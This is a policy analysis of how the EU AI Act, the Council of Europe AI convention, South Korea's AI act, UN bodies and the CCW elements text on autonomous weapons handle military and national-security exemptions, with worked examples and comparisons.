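Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved.

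The words "where and in so far" tie the exemption to an activity, not to a piece of software. An army's use of a program can be exempt from the Act while police use of the same program is covered.

The word "exclusively" matters most to the seller. According to Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a product sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act. Its maker must comply even if most of the buyers are armies. The word restrains armies much less, because an army can usually describe a particular use as purely military. According to the recital, an army can also use a civilian product "with or without modification" without bringing that use under the Act.

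The recital's opening sentence leaves out "exclusively", which makes the exemption look broader than it is. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the narrower wording of Article 2(3) should prevail.

The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a company that runs surveillance drones for a defence ministry gets the same exemption as the ministry, and a ministry is not exempt merely for being a ministry. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exemption depends on the purpose or use of the system, not on who operates it. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

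Suppose a defence ministry uses AI to rank applicants for accounting jobs. Hiring software is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so to avoid the Act's requirements the ministry would have to argue that recruiting accountants is exclusively a defence purpose. It might try, since the Act does not define "military" or "defence". The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty. It held that EU rules on working time can cover soldiers, but not during activities such as military operations and operational training. A court that took the same approach to AI would consider what the system is used for rather than who uses it.

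Another sentence in Article 2(3) exempts some software that nobody sells or deploys in the EU. If an American company runs a targeting program in Virginia and sends the results to a European army, the Act does not apply as long as the army uses them only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, though the Act does cover tests in real-world conditions. So even without the military exemption, a company could build a targeting system and test it in a laboratory without coming under the Act. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, covers development too.

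The military exemption also refers only to "AI systems", while the research exemptions refer to "AI systems or AI models". The Act has separate duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, so a company that offers a large language model to the public seems to have those duties even if an army is among its customers. It is less clear whether they apply to the maker of a model built for one army alone. That maker could rely on the opening words of Article 2(3), which protect member states' powers over national security.

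The clause does not require a company to declare that it is relying on the exemption, so regulators may be unable to dispute a system's purpose because they don't know the system exists. The company also does not have to show that the system's design fits the claimed purpose, as the CWC's type-and-quantity test would require.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended several parts of the AI Act. It changed two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but it did not change the military exemption in paragraph 3, which appears as before in the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, which matters to anyone who moves a military system into civilian use.

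### One system, from army to police and back

A European company might write software that compares faces in live video with a watch list, and build the first version for an army. While that version is in the laboratory, the AI Act would not apply to it, both because it is still in development and because its only purpose is military.

The army then installs the system at checkpoints to recognise enemy fighters. The Act still applies to neither the army nor the company, because the company sells the system only for that purpose.

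A child goes missing near a base, and the army lends the system to the local police for two days. The Act now applies to the police, even for such a short loan. The European Commission would expect them to check that the system complies before they use it. The Act bans live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, except in certain cases such as a targeted search for a missing person. To use that exception, the police need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

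The company sells the system to several police forces. The Act applies to the company as the provider and to the police as users. The restrictions on live face recognition have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties for this kind of system were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, the company does not have to meet the Act's requirements on training data, technical records and human oversight.

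Even after that date, the company may have trouble meeting those duties for the police product. The Act did not cover the original version, so the company may not have kept suitable records of where its training pictures came from, and it could not recreate them later. The army may also have classified the test results.

After two years of police use, the software has improved, and the army buys it back. The Act does not apply to the army's use, whether or not the army modifies the software. The company must still comply as the provider if it sells the same version to both customers, but a separate version made exclusively for the army falls outside the Act. In both cases, the police keep their duties under the Act.

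In another example from the Commission, the Act does not apply when a national intelligence agency hires a private operator to run live face recognition to gather intelligence. Police using the same software over the same square to look for a robbery suspect would need approval, and a passer-by could not tell which rules applied.

The EU AI Act's military exemption handles changes of use quite well on paper. A product does not keep its military status forever, and a civilian buyer cannot escape the Act by pointing to the product's origins. But the Act can be enforced only if somebody notices the change. If an army lends a product to the police for a search, the army has no duty to report the loan, and the police might describe the search as a national-security matter.

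### What the EU court has ruled on national security

Two judgments of 6 October 2020 limit how far a government can rely on that label. In *Privacy International*, the Court of Justice considered a British law that let ministers order telephone and internet companies to hand communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. Britain argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state.

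The court disagreed, because the law required private companies to process their customers' data and EU law already regulated that processing. The Commission's guidelines quote the court's central point that a measure taken to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The court also found that EU law did not allow general and indiscriminate transfers of this kind.

*La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store communications data. French law could also require them to run automated analysis of the data for possible terrorist threats. The court applied EU law again but gave the governments more leeway. A state facing a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable could order companies to store all users' communications data for a limited time. It could also order automated analysis under strict conditions,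 with review by a court or an independent body.

In the same judgment, the court distinguished these orders from measures a state carries out itself. EU rules on electronic privacy do not apply if an intelligence agency intercepts messages with its own equipment and places no duties on companies, although national law and human rights law still apply. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains that the court's approach depends on whether the state involves a private company.

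The AI Act's exemption takes the opposite approach to the privacy rulings, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity". If an intelligence agency makes a telecoms company run AI on its customers' data, EU law would probably apply under the privacy rulings but not under the AI Act's wording. According to the article on Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of the talks, and a future ruling might bring the Act's scope into line with the case law.

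Governments cannot escape EU law just by invoking security, and courts usually read exceptions strictly. A court could therefore reasonably require a genuine national-security purpose and refuse the exemption when a contractor also uses the same system for something else.

But the rulings probably do not go much further. In them, the court interpreted a privacy law that already regulated telephone and internet companies and set conditions for security measures. The AI Act's exemption expressly covers private companies as well as public bodies. A court can interpret that wording but would need a stronger legal ground to ignore it. The rulings also concerned intelligence and counter-terrorism. A contractor's program for guiding artillery is much closer to the core of the military exemption, and neither ruling gives a good reason to bring it under the Act.

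The rulings do help separate national security from ordinary policing. The court defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. In later cases, it held that the organisation of the courts and road safety did not qualify, so a police force could not exempt a speed camera by calling it a security measure.

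Terrorism is harder to classify because both the police and the intelligence services deal with it. The AI Act allows police to use live face recognition, with approval, for purposes that include preventing a terrorist attack. An intelligence agency can look for the same suspect without that approval. The Commission says the Act applies whenever somebody uses AI for law enforcement, but in a joint operation the police and the intelligence agency may describe the same search differently.

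Other EU laws still apply even if the AI Act does not cover the software. If the agency needs data from a telecoms company, the privacy rulings govern the company's part in the work.

### Security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Israel and Japan. The parties must ensure that the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

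The convention treats national security and defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The exemption is optional, so a government could apply the convention to its intelligence services. It also comes with the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes.

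Article 3(4) excludes defence unconditionally: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The exclusion applies automatically, and a government does not have to show anything to rely on it. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The drafters therefore did not have to conclude that military AI was harmless or already covered by other rules.

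If an intelligence service uses software at an airport to predict which travellers may be spies, the government can rely on Article 3(2), but a critic can still ask whether the service respected human rights and democratic institutions. If the army uses the same software to choose whom to detain near a front line, the government will rely on Article 3(4), and a critic can cite nothing in the convention. The army may still be violating the law of armed conflict or the European Convention on Human Rights, but the critic would have to cite those instead.

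The boundary between the two paragraphs is unclear because the convention does not define "national defence". A military intelligence unit that monitors foreign computer networks could plausibly claim either exemption, and it would have a strong incentive to choose the defence one, which carries no conditions. The explanatory report does keep regular police work within the convention's scope as long as national security interests are not at stake.

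The convention does not bind anyone yet. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three member ratifications are still needed.

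When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the convention to private companies. Other EU laws may also help, but the Act will not impose the convention's duties on a defence contractor whose product it does not cover. Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Ukraine and the United States have signed the convention but not ratified it, and Russia and China have not signed it.

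### South Korea's exemption by decree

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, energy and lending.

Article 4(2) exempts AI only if it is developed and used solely for national defence or national security and a presidential decree specifies it. This exemption is more predictable than the European one because a supplier can look up the decree instead of guessing how a court would read "exclusively".

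But the government that writes the decree also commands the army, and it can widen the exemption, within the limits of the act, without asking parliament to change the law. The decree offers more certainty than a purpose test but is somewhat less flexible, and if it names particular systems or users, it will need regular updates like any other list.

On one reading, the Korean wording also treats civilian products differently from the EU's. The original joins "developed" and "used" with a raised dot that can mean "and" or "or". If it means "and", a commercial image-recognition program is not exempt when the army starts using it, because its developer made it for civilian customers. Under the EU's clause, the army's use would be exempt no matter who the program was made for. If the dot means "or", the two laws are much closer.

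### The UN's civilian panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years and publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. It met in Geneva in 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

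The resolution's preamble limits the resolution and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts. In their second revised draft (UN, 2025), they only described the Global Digital Compact, an earlier UN agreement, as dealing with the non-military domain. In the next draft, they specified that the new resolution "does not touch" the development or use of military AI. In the draft of 17 July, they extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do, and the Assembly kept that wording.

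Under the earlier wording, an expert could have argued that only the resolution was civilian and that the panel could still study military risks if its research led there. The final wording makes that argument hard to make.

However, it does not define the "non-military domain". The panel could presumably assess how well a general-purpose AI model finds flaws in software, because banks and hospitals need to know, but armies and spies would be just as interested. If the panel then examined how a military cyber unit might use the same model, a government could object that it had exceeded its mandate.

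The exclusion of military uses from the UN panel and dialogue matters less than the one in the AI Act, because neither body can bind anyone. The resolution requires the panel's report to be "non-prescriptive", and the dialogue produces summaries. Governments still lose a shared account of the facts about military AI from a panel that includes scientists from rival countries, and a regular occasion to discuss military AI with companies present. Officials preparing the first dialogue confirmed that military uses fell outside its mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

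The Assembly adopted the August resolution by consensus. According to the UN account of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries, stressed fair access to the technology, while Denmark, speaking for the EU, praised the panel's scientific independence. That consensus had ended by early 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members over a strong American objection, as Newsday (2026) reported.

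A separate set of UN resolutions deals only with military AI. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* states that it does not cover AI "in the civilian domain". Its follow-up passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN. The United States and Russia voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The follow-up led only to informal exchanges, and SIPRI found that many discussions of AI and international security were still exploratory. Talks on autonomous weapons continue separately.

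Separate UN forums therefore discuss the military and civilian uses of an AI system, even when armies and companies use the same one. A delegate who wants to ask what happens when police adopt a military program would have to raise the question in both forums or persuade one of them to extend its mandate.

### The November vote

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. A Russian newspaper, quoting RIA Novosti, gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

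The draft, as EconoTimes describes it, backs the UN as a place for governments to discuss AI and development, but it covers only civilian uses. Western governments opposed it for other reasons. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies, and Britain that it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU, argued that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

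Some governments outside these camps had reservations too. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second dialogue.

None of the objections that EconoTimes reported concerned the military exclusion. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, called AI a technology "for all" and accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions, but the text he was promoting left out the uses of AI that have mattered most in Russia's own war. Russia and its opponents appear to agree on excluding military uses.

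### The American accord and Amodei's outline

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. Its main recent agreement with the industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

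These commitments cover how companies supervise their own work, and none limits what the armed forces may do with a finished model. An auditor might find that a company had weak controls over a model it supplied to the Pentagon, but the audit would not determine whether the Pentagon may use that model to select targets.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require frontier AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

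These measures also regulate how models are made, not how they are used in war. They could still affect military AI indirectly, because a company would have to assess a dangerous model before providing it to any customer, including an air force. The effect would depend on which companies and models Congress covered. If Congress exempted models built under classified contracts, the tests might not apply to the most capable military versions. Amodei's outline is not a bill, so there is no such clause to examine yet.

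### How the exemptions compare

| Rule | What it leaves out | Condition on the exemption | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes | The purpose must be exclusive | Binding, but some duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Council of Europe, Article 3(2) | National security activities, if the state chooses | Respect for international law and democratic institutions | Not yet in force |
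| Council of Europe, Article 3(4) | Matters relating to national defence | None | Not yet in force |
| South Korea, Article 4(2) | AI only for defence or national security | A presidential decree must specify it | Binding |
| UN panel and dialogue | Everything outside the "non-military domain" | None | Bodies that cannot bind states |

The two binding laws have the more precise exemptions, probably because companies need to know whether they face a fine, whereas diplomats could leave "national defence" vague since nobody had to apply the term immediately.

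### Why governments want the exemptions

The EU gives its reasons in Recital 24. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and a separate part of the treaty covers defence policy. The recital also describes public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For national security, it cites the special nature and operational needs of the work and the national rules that already govern it.

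The argument that the EU lacks the power to regulate military AI is strong for soldiers in combat. Member states never gave the EU authority to decide how their armies fight, and a law designed mainly for the internal market would be a strange place to start regulating that. The argument is weaker for companies that sell to armies. The EU already has rules on defence procurement and on transfers of military goods between member states, with exceptions for essential security interests. It could have asked suppliers of military AI to keep technical records without regulating how armies fight.

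The recital refers military AI to international law, which is the right law for the use of force. The law of armed conflict requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, and the AI Act contains nothing comparable. But the law of armed conflict has no detailed rules for software companies on training data or record-keeping, and states that review new weapons for legality usually do so in private.

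The need for secrecy is a better reason to adapt the rules than to drop them all. A public description of how a targeting system works could help an enemy deceive it. The EU faced a milder version of this problem with police and border systems, and put their registrations in a non-public section of its database. Regulators could have handled some military records similarly, although member states would have worried about leaks and about giving EU officials access.

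The United States objected more broadly at the UN, warning that the resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The article connects this position with President Trump's aim of winning what he calls a race for global dominance in AI. The warning exaggerates what the resolution did, since it only convened informal exchanges. It makes more sense as a fear about later steps, because governments often begin with talks and go on to negotiate rules.

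Critics of the European exemption worry more about military AI being reused in civilian life than about its use in war. A company can develop a surveillance system for an army without following the AI Act and then offer it to the police. The Act applies from that point, but the police may get a product whose makers never had to consider civilians' rights. Critics also object that the exemption covers private companies doing national-security work, because these companies have commercial reasons to interpret it broadly.

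Their case is strongest on national security. The same agencies, suppliers and cameras may serve both intelligence work and policing, and the EU court has already had to stop governments from invoking national security too broadly. Their case is weaker on combat systems, because few of the Act's duties were written for the battlefield and some would make little sense there. For example, the Act requires certain users of high-risk AI to tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, which would be impractical for an artillery officer.

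## Which rules for military AI already use general tests instead of lists?

Governments that exclude armed forces from their AI laws have written some rules for military AI elsewhere, and these rules name almost no products. The most detailed is the elements text, a set of building blocks for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

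The elements text uses a general test that covers weapons based on what they can do, regardless of what their makers or owners intend. This test differs from the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Some delegates proposed a test of purpose, but the group rejected it.

### What a weapon is capable of

The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft that Robert in den Bosch, chair of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), kept revising as the talks went on. The December 2025 version describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The description doesn't mention drones, missiles or types of software, so it would cover both a weapon that finds tanks with a YOLO object detector and one that uses a method nobody has invented yet.

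Under the same draft, a weapon can still fit the description even if an operator sets its parameters. If a soldier tells a drone to search one valley for tanks for an hour, the soldier has limited the search, but the drone still picks the tank.

In the last week of talks, delegates argued over the chair's suggestion to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage. Israel liked this wording because it tied the components more closely to those functions. Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium backed a British proposal to restore "can", according to the machine-made transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). At an earlier sitting, Ireland opposed another suggestion, "designed to", as a loophole that would narrow the text further, according to the United Nations transcript.

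Ireland had good reason to worry. Suppose a company sells an attack drone that waits for an operator's approval before it strikes, but can finish the attack alone if it loses its radio link. The company could argue that the drone falls outside a "designed to" test because it was designed for human approval and the other mode is only a backup. A "can" test would still count the drone as an autonomous weapon, since it is able to finish the attack alone.

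On the closing day, the chair stated the group's understanding for the record. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that the description does not depend on "the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function". He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms, according to the United Nations transcript.

The CWC also starts with a capability, toxicity, and then exempts chemicals held for permitted purposes. The elements text covers a broad class without exemptions, and it does not need them because owning or using an autonomous weapon does not in itself break a rule. If the text had banned the whole class, navies would have demanded an exception for the guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react.

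### When a person has already chosen the target

One sentence excludes a system from the class when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Without it, the text might cover many ordinary guided missiles that find their own way to a ship the pilot has chosen.

Norway gave examples of what it thought did and did not count as choosing a specific target or group. An operator who picks out one enemy vehicle by its licence plate has chosen a specific target, and so has one who picks "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". An operator who sends a weapon after three fighters in different parts of the battlefield has not chosen a specific group. The chair took a similar view on the closing day, saying that a particular formation that soldiers have identified is a specific group, but a category such as enemy vehicles is not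 if the weapon selects which ones to attack.

Brazil and Ireland objected that a choice of target can become outdated. By the time a slow munition reaches a road, for example, civilian lorries may have replaced the tanks it was meant to hit. Brazil therefore wanted the operator to decide the circumstances of the attack as well as the target. Israel answered that what matters most is who picks the target, whatever the timing. China pointed out that some weapons since the First World War have waited for a target to set them off. Their operators cannot know in advance when that will happen, so a condition about timing would class many non-autonomous weapons as autonomous.

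China's objection works against a rule about the exact moment, but not against Brazil's broader wording. As a compromise, Singapore suggested that the operator take the "anticipated circumstances" into account. The chair's closing explanation defined a specific group without mentioning time, so an army could argue that a target chosen in the morning is still its choice that night.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the description should refer to "lethal force". Greece, Israel and South Korea wanted it to, but Belgium warned that this might leave out cyber weapons and weapons meant to injure. The December draft had already partly addressed this by keeping a system in the class even when somebody uses it only to damage objects or cause injury.

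### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The draft's most useful general test is a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances of their use.

The commander must be able both to anticipate a weapon's effects and to limit them. The ban applies if an officer knows that a swarm will attack every warm engine it finds in a town but cannot limit the attacks to military vehicles. It also applies if an officer can confine a weapon to one square kilometre but does not know what it will attack there.

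The reference to circumstances means that the same weapon can be lawful in one situation and unlawful in another. For example, a torpedo that homes in on engine noise might be acceptable in an empty stretch of ocean during a naval battle but unacceptable outside a fishing port. Neither a list of weapons nor a limit on computing power could make that distinction.

The test has weaknesses. It restricts use but not possession. The commander applies it before the attack, probably in secret, and nobody outside the army checks the answer. It also refers back to what the law of armed conflict already requires, so a sceptical government can say that it adds nothing. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that the ban (paragraph 32 of the July draft) and a separate paragraph requiring such weapons to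 be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable together give practical form to the old prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. The chair did not mention paragraph 32 when he listed his changes on 3 September, so the ban appears to have survived.

To keep effects under control, the December draft also recommended that states limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. These limits are a rough counterpart to the CWC's type-and-quantity test. Although a ministry can copy software without limit, an operator can still cap the number of attacks, for example at three.

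### The clause that disappeared

The December draft came closest to a general-purpose criterion in its clause on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such weapons. They could still keep or acquire some "solely for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures", in the "minimum quantity necessary", but had to destroy them afterwards.

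Critics called the exception a loophole at an online meeting in January. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair replied that he had taken the idea from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs. Participants answered that the convention bans a particular kind of weapon, whereas the draft would let states hold weapons that the law of war already forbids. One also noted that the chair had copied the exception without the duty to report on it.

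The missing reports were the more serious fault. An army that wants to train soldiers against a lawless drone may well need one, just as a laboratory testing gas masks may need some sarin. But nobody can judge a "minimum quantity" without knowing how many drones the army has and how it uses them. The phrase would mean even less for software, since a single copy kept for training can equip any number of drones.

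On 3 September, the day before the group finished, the chair removed the former paragraph 34. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. He suggested that negotiators might return to the subject. Austria regretted the loss of a paragraph that "contained manufacturing and other issues", according to the United Nations transcript. Brazil and Belgium also regretted its removal.

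Austria's description fits the December clause, and the ICRC had counted paragraph 34 of the July draft as a prohibition. The exception for training and countermeasures is therefore almost certainly not in the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The change closed a loophole but also removed the draft's only direct limit on building and storing such weapons. States made a similar choice in 1925, when they banned the use of poison gas but not its manufacture.

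### Weapons triggered by people

The ICRC proposed adding a ban that does not depend on a commander's judgment. It would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the description that a weapon compares with its sensor data, such as a heat pattern or the outline of a tank.

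The first phrase comes from the 1997 landmine treaty, the Ottawa Convention, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty lists no models, so it also covers future designs. CCW members had adopted a looser test in 1996, which covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode in this way. Critics complained that a maker could claim some other main purpose, and the Ottawa Convention's negotiators dropped "primarily".

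The Ottawa Convention allows mines designed for vehicles, even when they have a device that explodes if somebody tampers with them. Members have disagreed about vehicle mines that a person walking past can set off because they have tripwires or very sensitive fuses. A government that considers only what the mine was designed for can call it legal, even though it can kill someone on foot.

The ICRC's wording would close part of this gap because it covers weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way. The ban would apply if an army bought a munition made to target lorries and reset it to target people. A sentry gun that fires at human shapes would be illegal from the start. A missile that homes in on radar signals would remain legal even though its explosion might kill the radar's crew, because its target profile is the radar. A munition that targets moving motorcycles is harder to classify,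 because its profile describes a machine but every moving motorcycle has a rider.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The weapon might fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects that police forces would want such weapons once they existed, and that armed groups would get hold of them. As a second safeguard, it proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives.

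The main objection to a ban on targeting people is that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and guards at an outpost under attack at night might want a gun that reacts faster than they can. Russia sees a humanitarian advantage in autonomous weapons generally and told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The claim that machines will be more careful than soldiers is plausible for identifying a tank but much weaker for recognising surrender, which people signal in many ways.

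When the group adopted its text, the chair did not list the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people among the subjects the text covered. Such a ban would be easier to apply than the test of anticipated effects, because an engineer can see whether the target profile describes a person without predicting a battle.

### What Türkiye thinks it accepted

Governments can join a consensus without agreeing on what it means. Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated its own interpretation and asked for it to be recorded.

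Türkiye said the text creates no new legal obligations and that "must" only reflects duties each state already has. Türkiye does not belong to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires its members to review new weapons for legality, so it reads the paragraph on legal reviews as giving it no new duties. It also said that the references to human control do not require constant, direct control, and that a weapon may act alone within limits a person has authorised beforehand.

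Much of this reading is fair. The group's mandate was to write elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument, and France and Portugal also reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty. The December draft let operators set the limits in advance, as Türkiye wants.

Türkiye went further, saying that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Without some access to them, an outsider would struggle to confirm that a weapon's effects can be anticipated. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control. That is close to a self-judging clause, since a government could describe almost any arrangement as control and nobody could contradict it.

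Austria objected from the other side, telling the September meeting that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the result fell well below its expectations. It still wanted states to use the text as the basis for negotiations. By August, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to do so, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

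### The November conference

The text then went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which had to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed hardest for a binding protocol. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that relays a Guardian report.

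The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Because the CCW works by consensus, either could block an agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both among the countries whose opposition prevented a treaty mandate. The Guardian puts more weight on Russia, whose objections delegates failed to overcome in an all-night session that ended on 21 November.

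The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the decision as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The outcome is slightly better than another round of open discussion because the group must now produce some kind of instrument, but it is much less than most participants wanted. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The rule under which 128 governments reached a common description of autonomous weapons also lets any one of them prevent that description from becoming binding. A wider agreement on military AI would face the same obstacle.

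### Everything short of the trigger

Even a binding protocol on these lines would leave out most military software, because it would cover only systems that include a weapon and carry out the whole sequence from identifying a target to attacking it. A program that recommends targets to an officer would not be covered, even if the officer spent only 20 seconds on each recommendation before approving it, because a person would still have intervened.

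Intelligence software is further from the text's subject. A program that reads intercepted messages and ranks people by suspicion may determine who appears on a target list months before an attack, but it doesn't carry or launch weapons. Software that sends fuel and spare parts to a front line has even less to do with the text, although an army may depend on it more than on any drone.

Some of these omissions are harmless, since a weapons treaty does not need to cover tyre deliveries. Omitting targeting advice is more serious, because such advice can contribute to as many deaths as an autonomous weapon. An army could also avoid the text by adding an approval button to a system that its officers never overrule. A rule about a weapon's capabilities cannot easily prevent this, because those capabilities are the same whether the officer is careful or careless.

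### Promises about all military AI

Some non-binding documents cover all military AI. The broadest test is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 governments have endorsed. It defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Its examples range from weapons and intelligence analysis to payroll and recruitment, so it covers the software that the CCW text leaves out.

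The declaration includes something like a purpose rule. States should give each military AI capability "explicit, well-defined uses" and design it to fulfil them. They should test it for those uses, train its operators, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. If a navy bought software to predict engine failures and later wanted to use it to choose which ships to sink, it would first have to define that as a use and test the software for it.

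But the declaration does not specify which uses are acceptable. A government can clearly define a terrible use, and only other law could prohibit it. Under the CWC, by contrast, a state can choose among the permitted purposes but cannot add new ones. The declaration also has no inspections, reports or complaints procedure. An early version from February 2023 included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which would have been one of the few firm limits on a named function. The version that governments endorsed that November left it out.

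The REAIM summits on responsible military AI produced similarly broad documents. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint that restored the commitment on nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Support shrank as the documents became more specific, though the change of government in Washington probably contributed too.

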